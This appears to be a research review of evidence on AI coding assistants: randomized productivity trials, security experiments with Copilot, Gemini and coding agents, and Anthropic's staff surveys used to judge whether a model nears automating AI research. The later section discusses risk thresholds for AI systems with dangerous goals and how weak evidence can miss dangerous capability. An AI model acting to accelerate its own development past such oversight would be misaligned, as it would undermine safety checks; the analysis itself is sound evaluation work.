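| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 71 minutes |
| Second experiment, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 49 minutes |
| Second experiment, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 58 minutes |

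Returning developers were faster with AI on average, although METR calls their result "a speedup of -18%", which is easy to misread as a slowdown. New developers were also faster on average, but the intervals for both groups include zero, so AI may have made no difference. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), a blog post, corrects other posts that presented the 18% as an established productivity boost. That figure comes from only ten people, and the difference between them and the new developers could easily be chance.

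*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a forum post, reanalyzed the public data and estimated that developers in the whole sample took 6% less time with AI. It gives no confidence interval. Combining METR's two estimates, with more weight on the more precise one, also gives a 6% reduction, with an interval from about 16% less time to 5% more.

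The change from +19% to −18% is harder to attribute to chance. If the two estimates were independent, a gap this large would arise only about 2% of the time without a real difference between the trials. Better tools could explain the difference, but so could other changes, since the second experiment included only ten of the original 16 developers, who worked on different tasks for lower pay.

Trials of the same question also tend to disagree more than their confidence intervals suggest. A LessWrong forum post reanalysing the first trial, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, assumes that trials of coding assistants vary as much as medical and economic trials typically do. On that assumption, 95% of repeat trials would find between 55% less time and 193% more time with AI, even if AI had not improved. Nobody knows whether the assumption is right, but if it is, almost any second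 result would have been compatible with the first.

METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before. It bases this mainly on conversations with participants and describes its data as very weak evidence for the size of the change. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) is less cautious. It states that the new data suggest "material acceleration" from recent models, but adds that the method is now unreliable.

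### Refusals, withheld tasks and lower pay

Developers who expect the most from AI have the most reason to avoid a trial that can randomly forbid it. One developer from the first trial felt torn about returning because taking part meant giving up AI on some tasks. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. If the people who refused would have gained more from AI than those who took part, the measured time saving is too small.

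The pay cut probably made refusals more common. A developer who expects to lose hours by working without AI may accept $150 an hour as compensation, but not $50. METR believes higher expectations of AI were the main cause, but pay and expectations changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

Participants also chose which tasks to submit. In METR's surveys, 30% to 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. These percentages don't show how many tasks were withheld, but METR thinks the problem affected a minority of tasks. Withholding them probably also made the measured time saving too small. The first trial may have had a milder form of the problem, since at least one participant held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting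 to do without AI.

An invented example shows how large the error can be. A developer has 100 tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI changes the time by −5% on 70 of them and by −50% on the other 30. The developer submits the 70 and withholds the 30, so the researchers measure a change of −5%. The true average is

0.7 × (−5%) + 0.3 × (−50%) = −18.5%

Randomization doesn't correct this, because it happens after the developer has decided which tasks to submit. A larger sample doesn't help either, since it only narrows the confidence interval around −5%. If the withheld tasks were three times as long as the others, AI would save 30% of the developer's total time.

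The example assumes that developers know which tasks AI will speed up. If AI slowed them down by 10% on the 30 withheld tasks, the true average change in task time would be −0.5%, so the measured saving of 5% would be too large. The first trial gave good reason to doubt developers' forecasts, although AI did better on the tasks where they had expected the most from it.

TFD found a similar pattern in the second experiment. On tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, AI reduced completion time by an estimated 12%, compared with 5% on the rest. The largest estimated saving for an individual developer was 25%. But TFD chose the one-hour cutoff after some experimentation, partly because it produced a larger difference, and reports no measure of uncertainty for either comparison.

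TFD then makes a rough adjustment for selection, assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing. It averages four figures: the 6% for the whole sample, the 25% for the developer who gained most, and each of these plus the seven-point difference between the two types of task. The average is a saving of about 20%. The values were deliberately chosen to make this estimate high, and TFD notes that no such method can truly correct for data that nobody collected.

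Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If developers gave up on the tasks that were slowest without AI, the average time measured without AI is too low, and AI seems to save less time than it does. In the first trial, developers had left almost equal numbers of tasks unfinished with and without AI.

### Time logs when agents work in parallel

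Developers who used agents told METR that they often worked on something unrelated while an agent was running, which made it hard to say how long the original task had taken. If a developer runs two agents for an hour and logs an hour for each task, the log shows two hours of work when only one was spent, and AI looks slower than it is. Logging only the minutes spent typing prompts may leave out time spent reading the results and remembering where each task stood, which makes AI look faster than it is. Comparing tasks done with and without AI doesn't cancel out these errors, because they arise mainly on tasks with AI.

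Some developers said the quality of their code, or how much they tested and documented it, depended on whether they could use AI. METR doesn't report which condition produced better work, so the direction of this bias is also unknown.

Agents also changed which tasks developers attempted, and the time saved on a task can differ from the value gained. In *Task Substitution and Uplift*, METR distinguishes AI's effect on the tasks people used to do, on the tasks they do now, and on the value of their work. If an agent helps a developer build a chart in one hour instead of ten, it cuts the time for that task by 90%, but the developer has not gained nine hours if they would never have spent ten hours on the chart.

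A further bias would make AI look too good. *cyborg evals*, another LessWrong post, suggests that software engineers now depend on language models so heavily that they are slower without them than engineers were before the models existed. Suppose a task took an hour by hand in 2022, and now takes 75 minutes by hand or an hour with AI. A trial will show a 20% saving, although the developer is no faster than in 2022. The 20% correctly describes what the developer would lose without AI today, but it overstates what AI has added since 2022. METR considers its estimate a likely lower bound on AI's benefit, which is reasonable if the comparison is with working without AI today, but less certain if it is with 2022.

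Some developers in the second experiment reported very high speedups. METR has no reliable measured effect to compare these reports with, so it can't tell whether the perception gap has closed since early 2025.

### Other ways to measure the effect

METR listed six alternatives, each of which would solve some of these problems at a price.

| Approach | Advantage | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay | More developers might agree to work without AI and follow the rules | More money per hour, and a short period may not be typical |
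| Observational data, such as transcripts of work with agents | Nobody has to give up AI | No randomized comparison |
| Questionnaires, alongside studies of how people spend their time | Can cover many people and kinds of work | Dependence on counterfactual estimates |
| The same fixed task for everyone | Developers can't withhold tasks | The task may not resemble their own work |
| Tests of what agents can do alone | No need to recruit developers | No direct measure of how agents affect people's work |
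| Randomizing developers instead of tasks | Less reason to withhold particular tasks | More refusals, since some people would have no AI at all, and less precise results |

METR had already tried using transcripts. Amy Deng analyzed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026 (METR, 2026). A language model read a summary of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the successful work without AI. Deng divided these estimates by the time each person had spent, counting every ten-minute period in which they typed at least one message. The ratios ranged from about 1.5 to 13, which would mean AI saved between 33% and 92% of the time.

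Deng treats these ratios as a soft upper limit on the true gain. When Deng compared the language model's time estimates with 34 human ones, the model's were usually longer, and staff who estimated their own time savings also gave lower figures. The transcripts cover only work for which people chose to use Claude Code, including some they would otherwise have skipped. Someone who works four times as fast for half the day but spends the other half in meetings gets only 2.5 times as much done.

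The person with the highest ratio averaged more than two main agents running at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. Deng concludes that METR's trials may understate AI's potential because developers did one task at a time. However, the seven people chose how to work, and the extra tasks they completed in parallel may have been less valuable.

METR's tests of agents working alone have become harder to use as the models have improved. In early 2026, the best models were already close to the top of the scale on an expanded set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

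Giving everyone the same task prevents developers from withholding work, but researchers still have to find people willing to do it without AI. *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, also on LessWrong, proposes estimating how long an engineer would have taken in 2022 instead, so that only engineers with the latest tools would do the tasks. Testing a new model on 50 tasks of about an hour each would cost around $10,000, or perhaps ten times as much with specialists. But the result would again depend on an estimate of the time needed without AI, even if someone other than the participant made it.

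METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoided asking anyone to work without AI by comparing two models. The researchers randomly assigned participants to Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, both from Anthropic, and gave them eight hours of active work to speed up a program that fine-tunes (further trains) an AI model. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. Because everyone had AI, the pilot can't show how much either model helped compared with no AI. It also used only one task, which had an unusually clear goal.

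### Speed and experience in two other studies

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned 52 programmers to work with or without a chat assistant that used OpenAI's GPT-4o. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with a Python library they had never used. The group with AI was not significantly faster (p = 0.391), and some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. But four of the 26 people without AI did not finish the second task, while everyone with AI did, so the time limit may have shrunk the measured difference in speed.

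Participants with AI found the tasks easier. The researchers asked about difficulty, enjoyment and learning but not speed, so the study can't show whether people mistook ease for speed. People without AI reported learning more, and they scored 4.15 points higher on a 27-point quiz (p = 0.010). The self-ratings of learning therefore differed in the same direction as the quiz scores, unlike the security ratings in the Stanford trial, which did not match the measured results.

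Shen and Tamkin's pilots also show how easily the speed result can change. In a pilot with 20 people, the group with AI was significantly faster, but many people in the other group struggled with ordinary Python syntax. The researchers added syntax hints for the main study, which found no significant difference in speed.

In an earlier pilot, 35% of participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the next pilot, about 25% did so despite a stricter warning. Breaking the rule makes the two groups more alike. If AI reduces an hour's work to 36 minutes and 35% of the control group use it, that group will average 51.6 minutes, and a true saving of 40% will look like 30%. Shen and Tamkin moved to another recruitment platform and used screen recordings to check that participants followed the rule.

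*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger time saving, but the comparison was not randomized. In late 2024, developers added a feature to a Java web application, and the median time was 30.7% lower for those with AI. The researchers gave AI to people who preferred working with it and drew the comparison group from the rest, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

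Borg and colleagues randomized only the second phase, in which 75 new participants, working without AI, extended the programs from the first phase. They found no significant difference in completion time or code quality between programs originally written with AI and those written without it. This is some evidence that faster work did not make the programs much harder for the next developer to extend, but the sample was too small to detect moderate effects reliably.

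The participants also rated their productivity on ten questions with five-point scales. Wittig and colleagues advise against treating such ratings as interchangeable with observed performance, since the two may measure different things. Five-point ratings also can't yield a perception gap in percentage points like the one calculated from the estimates in METR's first trial.

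## 2023–2026: Later security experiments with newer assistants

Most participants in the Stanford trial were students, and they used a model from 2022. Three later experiments tested commercial assistants, two of them mainly with professional developers. None found that AI made code significantly more or less secure.

In *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot*, Asare, Asokan and Nagappan (2023) gave 25 people, 23 of them students, two problems in C. One was to write a sign-in function, and the other, which proved harder, was to write a function that carries out the transactions listed in a file. Each person had Copilot for only one problem. The researchers assigned the combinations in rotation rather than at random, and scored each working solution by the share of listed weaknesses it avoided.

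On the harder problem, the median score was 54 out of 100 with Copilot and 42 without. On the sign-in function, it was 82 in both groups. The difference on the harder problem could easily be chance (p = 0.36), since it comes from ten solutions written with Copilot and eight written without, though the abstract presents it as better security on harder problems. The average scores on that problem, 57 and 50, differ by less than one flaw per program. People without Copilot were also less confident in their solutions to it, so the lower-scoring group was the less confident one, unlike in the Stanford trial.

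### Two Java tasks for 44 professionals

In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) recruited professional developers through the job platform Freelancer. The assistant was Copilot running GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Both tasks used security APIs, which provide ready-made functions for jobs such as encryption and are easy to use incorrectly.

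The first task was to open an encrypted connection to a server. The second was to give a desktop program permission to count the unread messages in a user's Gmail inbox. This task used OAuth, a system that lets a program access someone's account without their password.

Each developer did one task with Copilot and the other without any AI. The researchers randomized the order of the tasks and which one came with Copilot, with 11 people in each of the four combinations. On each task, 22 people had Copilot and 22 did not. Participants had two hours in total and could search the internet. The researchers told them that security would be graded and recorded their screens. They excluded five people for breaking the rules, for example by apparently using AI when it wasn't allowed.

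| | With Copilot | Without Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Connection task: working code | 22 of 22 | 22 of 22 |
| Connection task: average time | 14 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Gmail task: working code | 20 of 22 (91%) | 10 of 22 (45%) |
| Gmail task: average time | 23 minutes | 62 minutes |
| Fully secure code, either task | None | None |

Copilot had a statistically significant effect on whether the Gmail program worked, after adjustment for the developers' backgrounds (p = 0.007). The time savings of 46% and 63% are close to the 56% in the Copilot web server trial, which also used a short, self-contained task.

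### A connection that never checks the server's name

In the connection task, all 44 developers left out the same safeguard. When a program opens an encrypted connection, the server presents a certificate, a digital document that links the server's name to its encryption key. The program should check that a recognized authority issued the certificate and that the name on it matches the intended server.

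Suppose a banking program connects to `bank.example` over a café's Wi-Fi. An attacker who controls the network redirects the connection to another server and presents a genuine certificate for `attacker.example`, a site the attacker owns. The first check succeeds because a recognized authority issued the certificate. Only the second check would detect that the certificate belongs to someone else. Without that check, the program encrypts the customer's password and sends it to the attacker. The flaw doesn't show in ordinary use, because the program reaches the right server and works normally.

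Java performs the first check by default but leaves the second to the programmer when a program opens this kind of connection directly. Only three developers disabled the first check, one with Copilot and two without, and nobody added the second. Mousavi and colleagues conclude that security APIs should be safe by default, which would help developers whether or not they use AI.

### When everyone fails

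No program was fully secure, so the share of fully secure programs can't show whether Copilot helped or harmed security. The result would still have been zero out of 22 in both groups if Copilot had halved the average number of flaws from six to three, or if it had doubled the number. Mousavi and colleagues nevertheless take the equal failure rates as a sign that Copilot added no security risk in their setting.

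Counts of individual flaws are more informative. In the connection task, 18 people with Copilot and 19 without allowed an outdated version of the encryption protocol or failed to specify a version. Including the other two types of flaw, there were 41 flaws with Copilot and 43 without, or just under two per program in each group.

These counts are too small to settle the question. The protocol flaw was 5 percentage points less common with Copilot, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26 points less common to 17 points more common. Recent versions of Java disable the outdated protocols by default, so some programs that specified no protocol version may have been safe in practice.

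For the Gmail task, the reviewers examined only programs that worked or nearly worked. That probably favored the group without Copilot, because it excluded more of that group's weaker programmers. Five of the six types of flaw still appeared in both groups. For example, nobody used PKCE, which protects against thieves who intercept the one-time code that Google issues when a user gives permission. With PKCE, the program creates a secret before asking for permission and must reveal it to redeem the code, so a thief can't use the code alone. The sixth flaw, sending data without encryption, appeared in two programs, both written without Copilot.

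### Confidence with and without Copilot

After each task, participants rated on a five-point scale how strongly they agreed that their solution was secure, much as in the Stanford trial. The table groups their answers.

| Task | Condition | Disagreed | Neutral | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connection | With Copilot | 1 | 7 | 14 |
| Connection | Without Copilot | 3 | 2 | 17 |
| Gmail | With Copilot | 2 | 3 | 17 |
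| Gmail | Without Copilot | 5 | 3 | 14 |

Fewer people recognized their code as insecure when they had Copilot, but the difference was not statistically significant. Across the two tasks, participants called their code secure 31 out of 44 times with Copilot and just as often without it. Overconfidence was therefore common in both conditions, and Copilot did not clearly increase it.

The Gmail ratings are also hard to compare because 12 of the 22 people without Copilot had no fully working program. Some may have declined to call their code secure because it was unfinished, not because they had noticed a flaw.

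In the Stanford trial, people with the assistant rated their code as more secure than the control group rated theirs. That comparison doesn't show whether the control group's ratings were accurate. The Java experiment suggests that developers can badly overrate the security of code they wrote without AI, and that self-ratings are therefore weak evidence even for that code.

### A partial score for freelancers using Gemini

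For *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026), Jost, Horstmann and colleagues recruited developers through Upwork to write part of a website where users register, log in and save links. One group used no AI, another used the free version of Google's Gemini, and a third used the paid version. Each program earned one point for each of five common weaknesses it avoided, so the score could detect partial improvement.

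| | No AI (47) | Free Gemini (41) | Paid Gemini (50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average security score, out of 5 | 1.81 | 2.07 | 2.26 |
| Stored passwords insecurely | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| Open to SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Open to forged requests from other sites | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| Average self-rating of security | 5.23 | 5.41 | 5.48 |

The odds of avoiding a weakness were 1.54 times as high with paid Gemini as without AI (confidence interval 1.06 to 2.25), but the difference was not significant after correction for comparing three groups (p = 0.065). For free Gemini, the ratio was 1.31 (0.88 to 1.93). Both intervals exclude a loss as large as the Stanford trial's best estimate, which was that AI roughly halved the odds of secure code.

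This evidence is weaker than the sample size suggests. Jost and colleagues do not say that they assigned the groups at random. They excluded 30 of the 189 people who finished because they had used the wrong tools or none, then compared only programs that worked. Of the 67 people in the free Gemini group, 41 remained. If the people removed from this group were weaker programmers, excluding them would make Gemini look better than it was.

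Self-ratings were slightly higher in the groups with higher security scores. They were above 5 in every group, on what appears to be a seven-point scale, although the average program avoided only about two of the five weaknesses. Almost every program would have accepted forged requests, in which another website tricks a logged-in user's browser into making a change. Only four participants mentioned taking measures against this.

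### Asking the assistant about security

The 44 developers in the Java experiment knew that security would be graded, but only two deliberately raised it with Copilot. Five others used words such as "securely" that they had copied from the task description.

One of the two developers told Copilot to act as a security expert. Copilot's first answer contained all three flaws of the connection task, including code that accepted any certificate. When the developer asked it to double-check the security, Copilot fixed the certificate flaw. The other developer asked for a security review of a finished Gmail program and received several recommendations, including safer storage for credentials, but ended the task without acting on them.

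To test what would have happened if more people had asked about security, Mousavi and colleagues reopened the 38 chats that Copilot had saved and added a request to review the code and improve it "based on security best practices". In the connection task, Copilot fixed 13 of 14 protocol flaws and the one program that accepted any certificate. It added the missing name check in 42% of cases, and in 45% of the rest it gave relevant advice without changing the code.

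The review helped much less with the Gmail task. Copilot's suggestions included keeping secrets out of the program's files and encrypting stored access tokens, which work like temporary passwords. They also included protecting the tokens with hidden files or stricter file permissions, which the researchers considered inadequate, and they left out PKCE entirely. A developer who asked for a review and saw several improvements could become more confident even though serious flaws remained.

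The test also had no comparison prompt. A request to check the code again, without mentioning security, might have fixed some of the same flaws, so the results don't show how much the mention of security mattered. Because the researchers sent the request themselves, the test didn't measure whether developers would have understood the advice or followed it.

### From writing to reviewing

In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) studied how professionals divide their attention when AI writes the code. They interviewed 15 software engineers about security, then watched 14 of them work with Gemini CLI, a coding agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each engineer chose from three tasks, none of which mentioned security. Minutes after discussing security in detail, most left security requirements out of their first prompt. The paper reports in most places that all 14 did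 so, though one passage puts the number at 12.

Bappy and colleagues argue that AI shifts when programmers think about security, from writing code to reviewing it. A programmer who writes a function to update a user's profile has to decide how the program identifies who is making the request, but one who asks an AI for the whole function can skip that decision and may notice it only when reading the result.

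One engineer noticed that the agent had written a function that took the user's identity from the request itself, so anyone could change another person's profile by sending that person's ID. Another asked the agent whether any security concerns remained, and it identified a risk of attacks that overload the server. The other 12 found no security problems beyond those in their task. The two who did had different amounts of experience, but the sample is too small to show much about whether experience helps.

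The study had no group working without AI, so it can't show that AI caused the shift. Programmers also forget about security when they write code by hand, as the control groups in the experiments did. The study's tasks also didn't ask for security, but Mousavi and colleagues asked for it and still saw little attention to it.

Developers sound more cautious when they talk about AI in general. In *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (Klemmer, Horstmann and colleagues, 2024), 27 software professionals said they generally distrusted AI suggestions and checked them much as they would a colleague's code. In *My Code Is Less Secure with Gen AI* (Kudriavtseva, Hotak and Gadyatskaya, 2025), only about a quarter of the developers surveyed were confident in AI-generated code. Yet most participants in the Java experiment believed that the code they had just written with Copilot was secure. Developers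 can distrust AI in general and still be confident in their own work, perhaps because they assume that their review has caught the problems.

### Security instructions for current agents

The first prompt matters more with coding agents, because they may write a whole application before anyone reads the code. In *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, Andročec (2026) tested how much a security instruction changes what agents build. Two agents, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5, worked from 100 descriptions of web applications. Each agent built every application twice, once from the description alone and once with an added paragraph of specific security requirements, such as hashing passwords with a named method and protecting against forged requests.

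Automated scanners reported about 20 possible problems per application without the security paragraph and 13 or 14 with it. The adjusted reduction was 35% (confidence interval 29% to 40%) and was similar for both agents. Serious findings in code the agents wrote themselves fell from 103 to 54. Pearce and colleagues saw no improvement from a security request in 2021, but their wording was vaguer, their tool was much older and they tested only one flaw.

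The security paragraph also led the agents to include about twice as many outside libraries, and serious known vulnerabilities in those libraries rose from 198 to 344. The number per library did not rise, so the increase came from using more libraries. Some of these were unnecessary. Among comparable JavaScript applications that had no user accounts, 95% included a login or session library with the security paragraph, compared with 45% without it.

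Scanner findings are not confirmed vulnerabilities, and much of the improvement came from standard settings such as security headers and cookie options. The paragraph was also long and asked for extra features, so the mention of security may not explain all of its effect. Andročec expects less benefit when agents edit existing software, where earlier developers have already chosen the settings. The paper cites *SusVibes*, a benchmark of such tasks, in which hints about vulnerabilities did not help.

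### No randomized trial with 2026 agents

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published randomized trial comparing the security of code that people write with and without current coding agents. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) cites a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers in which 68% already used such agents daily at work.

The closest evidence from real use is observational. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of developers' recorded sessions with coding agents, found that "vibe-coded" changes, written almost entirely by the agent, introduced scanner-detected vulnerabilities at about 3.8 times the rate of changes written by humans alone. But this difference could be a selection effect, for example if developers give agents more web features and do more of the documentation or small fixes themselves.

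The older trials, which used Codex or GPT-4o, don't show whether a current agent would make a person's code more or less secure. Newer models may write safer code, but developers may also review less of it.

Researchers running a new trial would probably also struggle to find people willing to work without AI, as METR did in its second experiment. One person in the Gemini study's pilot quit after learning that they couldn't use AI, and Jost and colleagues then hid from participants that the study compared AI tools. Researchers could avoid this problem by giving everyone an agent and randomizing something else, such as whether the agent performs a security review before the developer sees the code. That would show whether the review helps, and whether it makes developers' self-ratings more accurate or only higher.

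## 2025–2026: Self-reports as safety evidence at AI companies

Randomized trials of current coding agents are scarce, so AI companies have often asked their staff how much a new model speeds up their work. In 2026, Anthropic used the answers as safety evidence to help judge whether a model was close to automating AI research.

Anthropic worries about a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of more capable AI. In its *Risk Report* (February 2026), the company warns that very fast automated research could upset the balance of power between countries, or let AI systems with dangerous goals cause catastrophic harm. Its safety policy therefore sets a threshold for stronger safeguards, which is crossed if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation makes AI progress dramatically faster, for example twice as fast.

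Knowing whether AI has doubled the pace of progress requires estimating how fast research would have gone without it. Developers in METR's first trial made a similar estimate about their own work and got it wrong.

### When models pass the tests

Anthropic had previously used automated research tasks to show that its models were below the threshold, because a model that fails at tasks an entry-level researcher can do cannot replace that researcher. A model that passes may still be unable to do the job, since the tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, which much research lacks.

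By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was at or near the maximum score on most tasks in one of Anthropic's internal test suites. On another suite it scored 0.613, just above the 0.6 that its designer considered equivalent to an entry-level researcher. Anthropic still concluded that the model was far from fully automating research, and that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, this conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

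Anthropic had previously surveyed its staff to study how AI was changing their work. In August 2025, 132 engineers and researchers reported a productivity gain of 50%, according to The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*.

### Sixteen answers about Claude Opus 4.6

In the February survey, Anthropic asked whether Opus 4.6 was more likely than not to become a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model carry out long tasks). It included infrastructure and maintenance staff to make the group more representative. Some of their experience was with earlier versions of the model.

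Anthropic wrote that none of the 16 believed Opus 4.6 met this standard. Respondents said it could not manage a vague, week-long task on its own and didn't know enough about the company to set priorities. They estimated that it raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100% and a mean of 152%, according to the model's system card (a safety document published with a new model), as quoted by lifearchitect (2026) in *The Memo*.

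Anthropic reasoned that a model unable to replace the company's most junior researchers was far from able to replace all of them. It also treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields, so a model that could not automate AI research was unlikely to automate weapons or energy research either. METR thinks this is probably right, but notes that Anthropic gave no explicit argument for it.

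### METR's objections to the survey

In its May 2026 review, METR agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish this. METR relied instead on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field in the months since its release. With only the evidence in the risk report, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

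One serious problem was the wording of the answer options. The lowest probability that respondents could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had thought there was a 40% chance that Opus 4.6 could soon replace a junior researcher, they would all have chosen this answer. Anthropic could then have reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold, even though a 40% chance is far from a very low risk.

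The final count also differed from the first answers, in which five of the 16 had chosen a higher probability. Anthropic contacted these five and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier standard, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR, which saw only summaries of the conversations, had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on them. But Anthropic questioned only the people whose answers implied a higher risk, so the follow-ups could not identify anyone who had underestimated the model by misreading the question.

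One of the five never directly said that the model fell short. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the answer as a no. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people gave a probability below 50%, four of them after a follow-up, and one did not answer the question.

The survey's framing may have lowered the estimates too. Its introduction described it as a main input for deciding whether the model had reached the next safety level, and the key question appeared under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered the framing and the small sample lesser problems. If 17% of Anthropic's technical staff had believed that Opus 4.6 met the standard, a random sample of 16 would have had about a 5% chance of including none of them. A larger sample would give a more precise estimate of staff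 opinion but wouldn't show whether that opinion was correct.

METR doubted these self-reports because of its own trials of developer productivity. It was especially skeptical that employees who had spent little time with a model could judge how much better it might perform with improved tools.

METR's remaining objection applies even if every respondent was right. AI could greatly accelerate research without completely replacing anyone, for instance by writing all the code, running all the experiments and analyzing the results while people choose the direction. Asking whether AI could replace a junior researcher might not reveal that speedup.

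METR expected Anthropic to correct the count and published a second version of its review that allowed for the correction. Anthropic could veto publication of either version, which weakens the review as an external check, but Anthropic removed nothing.

### A fourfold productivity gain

In April 2026 Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a considerably more capable model. Anthropic could no longer use its automated research tasks to show that a model was below the threshold, and it again asked staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher. Of 18 respondents, one thought Mythos Preview already could, and four thought there was a 50% chance that it could after three months of work on scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that discussing the question with respondents would lower these numbers, as it had for Opus 4.6, but this time it did not follow up.

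The proportion was no higher than in the first answers about Opus 4.6, when five of 16 gave at least even odds. The wording may have changed, and the groups are too small for a firm comparison. A survey of this size could easily miss a large improvement between models.

Anthropic also asked technical staff how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than with no AI. METR describes this as a Slack poll of 130 people. The geometric mean of their answers, an average that gives very high values less weight, was about fourfold. If that held for all their work, a task that takes an hour without AI would take 15 minutes.

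Anthropic took the figure seriously but argued that it did not imply a doubling in the pace of AI progress. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas at scale, and AI does not give them more of it. Anthropic estimated that productivity gains would have to be roughly ten times larger, or about fortyfold, to double the pace.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this estimate. Redwood, an AI safety organization, takes the fourfold gain to mean that AI is as useful as having every technical employee work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. Its rough model of research is

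speed of AI research = (speed of labor)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

If labor becomes four times as fast and computing power stays the same, research becomes 4^0.55, or about 2.14, times as fast. Redwood assumes that this research accounts for two-thirds of AI progress and that the rest comes from larger training runs, which faster employees don't affect. Overall progress is then 2/3 × 2.14 + 1/3, or about 1.76, times as fast as without AI.

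| Speed of labor with AI | Speed of AI research | Overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55 times (Redwood's own guess) | 1.27 times | 1.18 times |
| 4 times (the staff survey, taken literally) | 2.14 times | 1.76 times |
| 5.3 times | 2.5 times | 2 times (the threshold) |
| 40 times (Anthropic's estimate of what a doubling requires) | 7.6 times | 5.4 times |

The bottom row applies the formula outside the range Redwood trusts, which is gains of less than about thirtyfold. The exponents are also uncertain. Redwood considers labor exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, and with those a fourfold gain would speed up progress by a factor of 1.3 to 2.1. So if the staff's figure were literally true, Anthropic might be well below its threshold or already past it.

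Redwood's author did not believe the fourfold figure and guessed that AI was as useful as working 1.55 times faster. The author thought well-informed Anthropic employees would give a number closer to 1.5 than to 4. If the fourfold gain were real, the author would expect AI to automate coding in about 1.3 years instead of four.

The disagreement may stem partly from what the employees were asked. They could have compared how long last week's tasks took with how long they would have taken by hand, or estimated how many extra colleagues would be as useful as the AI. Redwood points out that doubling the staff is worth much less than doubling everyone's speed, and criticizes Anthropic for publishing almost nothing about the survey. According to the website Tokenfeed, Anthropic itself believes the true gain is somewhat lower than four.

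### Speed and value

METR tried to separate some of these meanings in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The respondents included software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents gave much lower answers about the value of their work, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. METR defines value as what the respondent, their team or their managers would find valuable.

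Suppose a researcher spends 32 hours of a 40-hour week on experiments that AI doesn't speed up. In the other eight hours, the researcher uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken 80 hours by hand. Without AI, the same work would have taken 112 hours, so the researcher was 2.8 times as fast. But the researcher would never have spent 80 hours on a dashboard. If the team considers it as useful as 16 hours of experiments, the week produced 48 hours' worth of value instead of 40, which is only 1.2 times as much.

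In Anthropic's August 2025 survey, employees reported that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done without it, according to The AI Report. A company that wants to know whether AI is speeding up research should therefore ask about value, although METR acknowledges that people find value harder to judge.

Answers to METR's survey suggest that people find it hard to estimate how AI affects the value of their work. METR asked respondents how long they would have needed to produce equally valuable work without AI, and separately what fraction of that value they would have produced without it. Someone who needs twice as long produces half as much in the same time, so the two answers should have corresponded, but they differed noticeably. Answers to the value questions were moderately correlated, so respondents were fairly consistent, but their estimates could still have been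 wrong.

METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR leans towards the explanation that they were more realistic because they knew about the perception gap in its first trial. They may also have overcorrected, or done work for which AI was less useful.

METR also examined the seven respondents who had given at least two estimates of a tenfold or greater gain in value. It could view public results of the work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. In a third case, agents seemed to be doing a lot of productive work, but METR thought this reflected speed or quantity more than value.

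These results do not describe technical workers in general. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and other respondents came from its staff's professional networks, so selection effects are likely. Respondents also recalled a 1.3-fold gain in value for March 2025, around when METR's first trial measured a slowdown. This discrepancy does not prove the respondents wrong, because the two groups did different work and the trial measured time instead of value.

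### Whether errors make surveys too cautious

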